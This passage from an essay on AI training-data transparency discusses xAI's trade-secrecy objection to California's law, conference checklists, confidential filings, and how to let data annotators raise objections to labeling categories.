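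xAI also objects to California's training-transparency law on grounds of trade secrecy, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible for some sources, but California's lawyers say the company has not identified a single secret that it would have to publish. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge who refused to suspend the act complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company that objects to a question about its sources should at least have to show a court or regulator, in private, what it would lose. The trade-secrecy argument is weaker against a question such as whether annotators were allowed to object, because it is harder to see how a rival could profit from the answer.

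### Ways to get better answers

Conferences can make it less risky for authors to be frank. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations, and a "no" on its checklist is usually not a reason for rejection. In 2025 EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, began publishing authors' completed checklists with their papers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Publication lets more people catch a false answer, but it may also make authors more guarded. Organisers could check for this by comparing answers from before and after the change.

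For companies, confidential filing could help. The EU's technical files show that a law can give regulators a detailed record while protecting trade secrets. A client could file its name, its instructions and its reasons for the categories, and publish only the categories and the number of objections. But data workers and data subjects couldn't read the full record, so they couldn't dispute it. For the files to be used, regulators would need the staff to read them and the power to publish findings.

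Independent interviews with data workers would be a better check on answers about power than any document. Confidentiality agreements are an obstacle, so the law would have to let workers talk to an interviewer without breaking their contracts. It could also make the client pay for an interpreter. Miceli and colleagues' interviews with workers and managers lasted 65 minutes on average. At that length, interviewing five workers on each of 50 datasets would take about 270 hours, plus travel, translation and analysis. A regulator could afford this for a random sample of datasets.

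These requirements apply after somebody has made the dataset. NeurIPS required authors to submit their data in final form by 6 May 2026, so they could use the new fields to describe a bad decision but seldom to prevent one. Funders and university ethics boards review projects earlier, and could require the same answers before they release money or approve a study.

A commercial order has no such stage, but a law could set requirements through the contract. The client could be required to name the person who approved the categories and to pay the contractor to test them on sample pictures for a day. The contractor would list in writing the pictures that fit no category. Eva, who thought the five ethnicities "very debatable", would then have had a reason to tell her client during paid work, while the categories were still easy to change.
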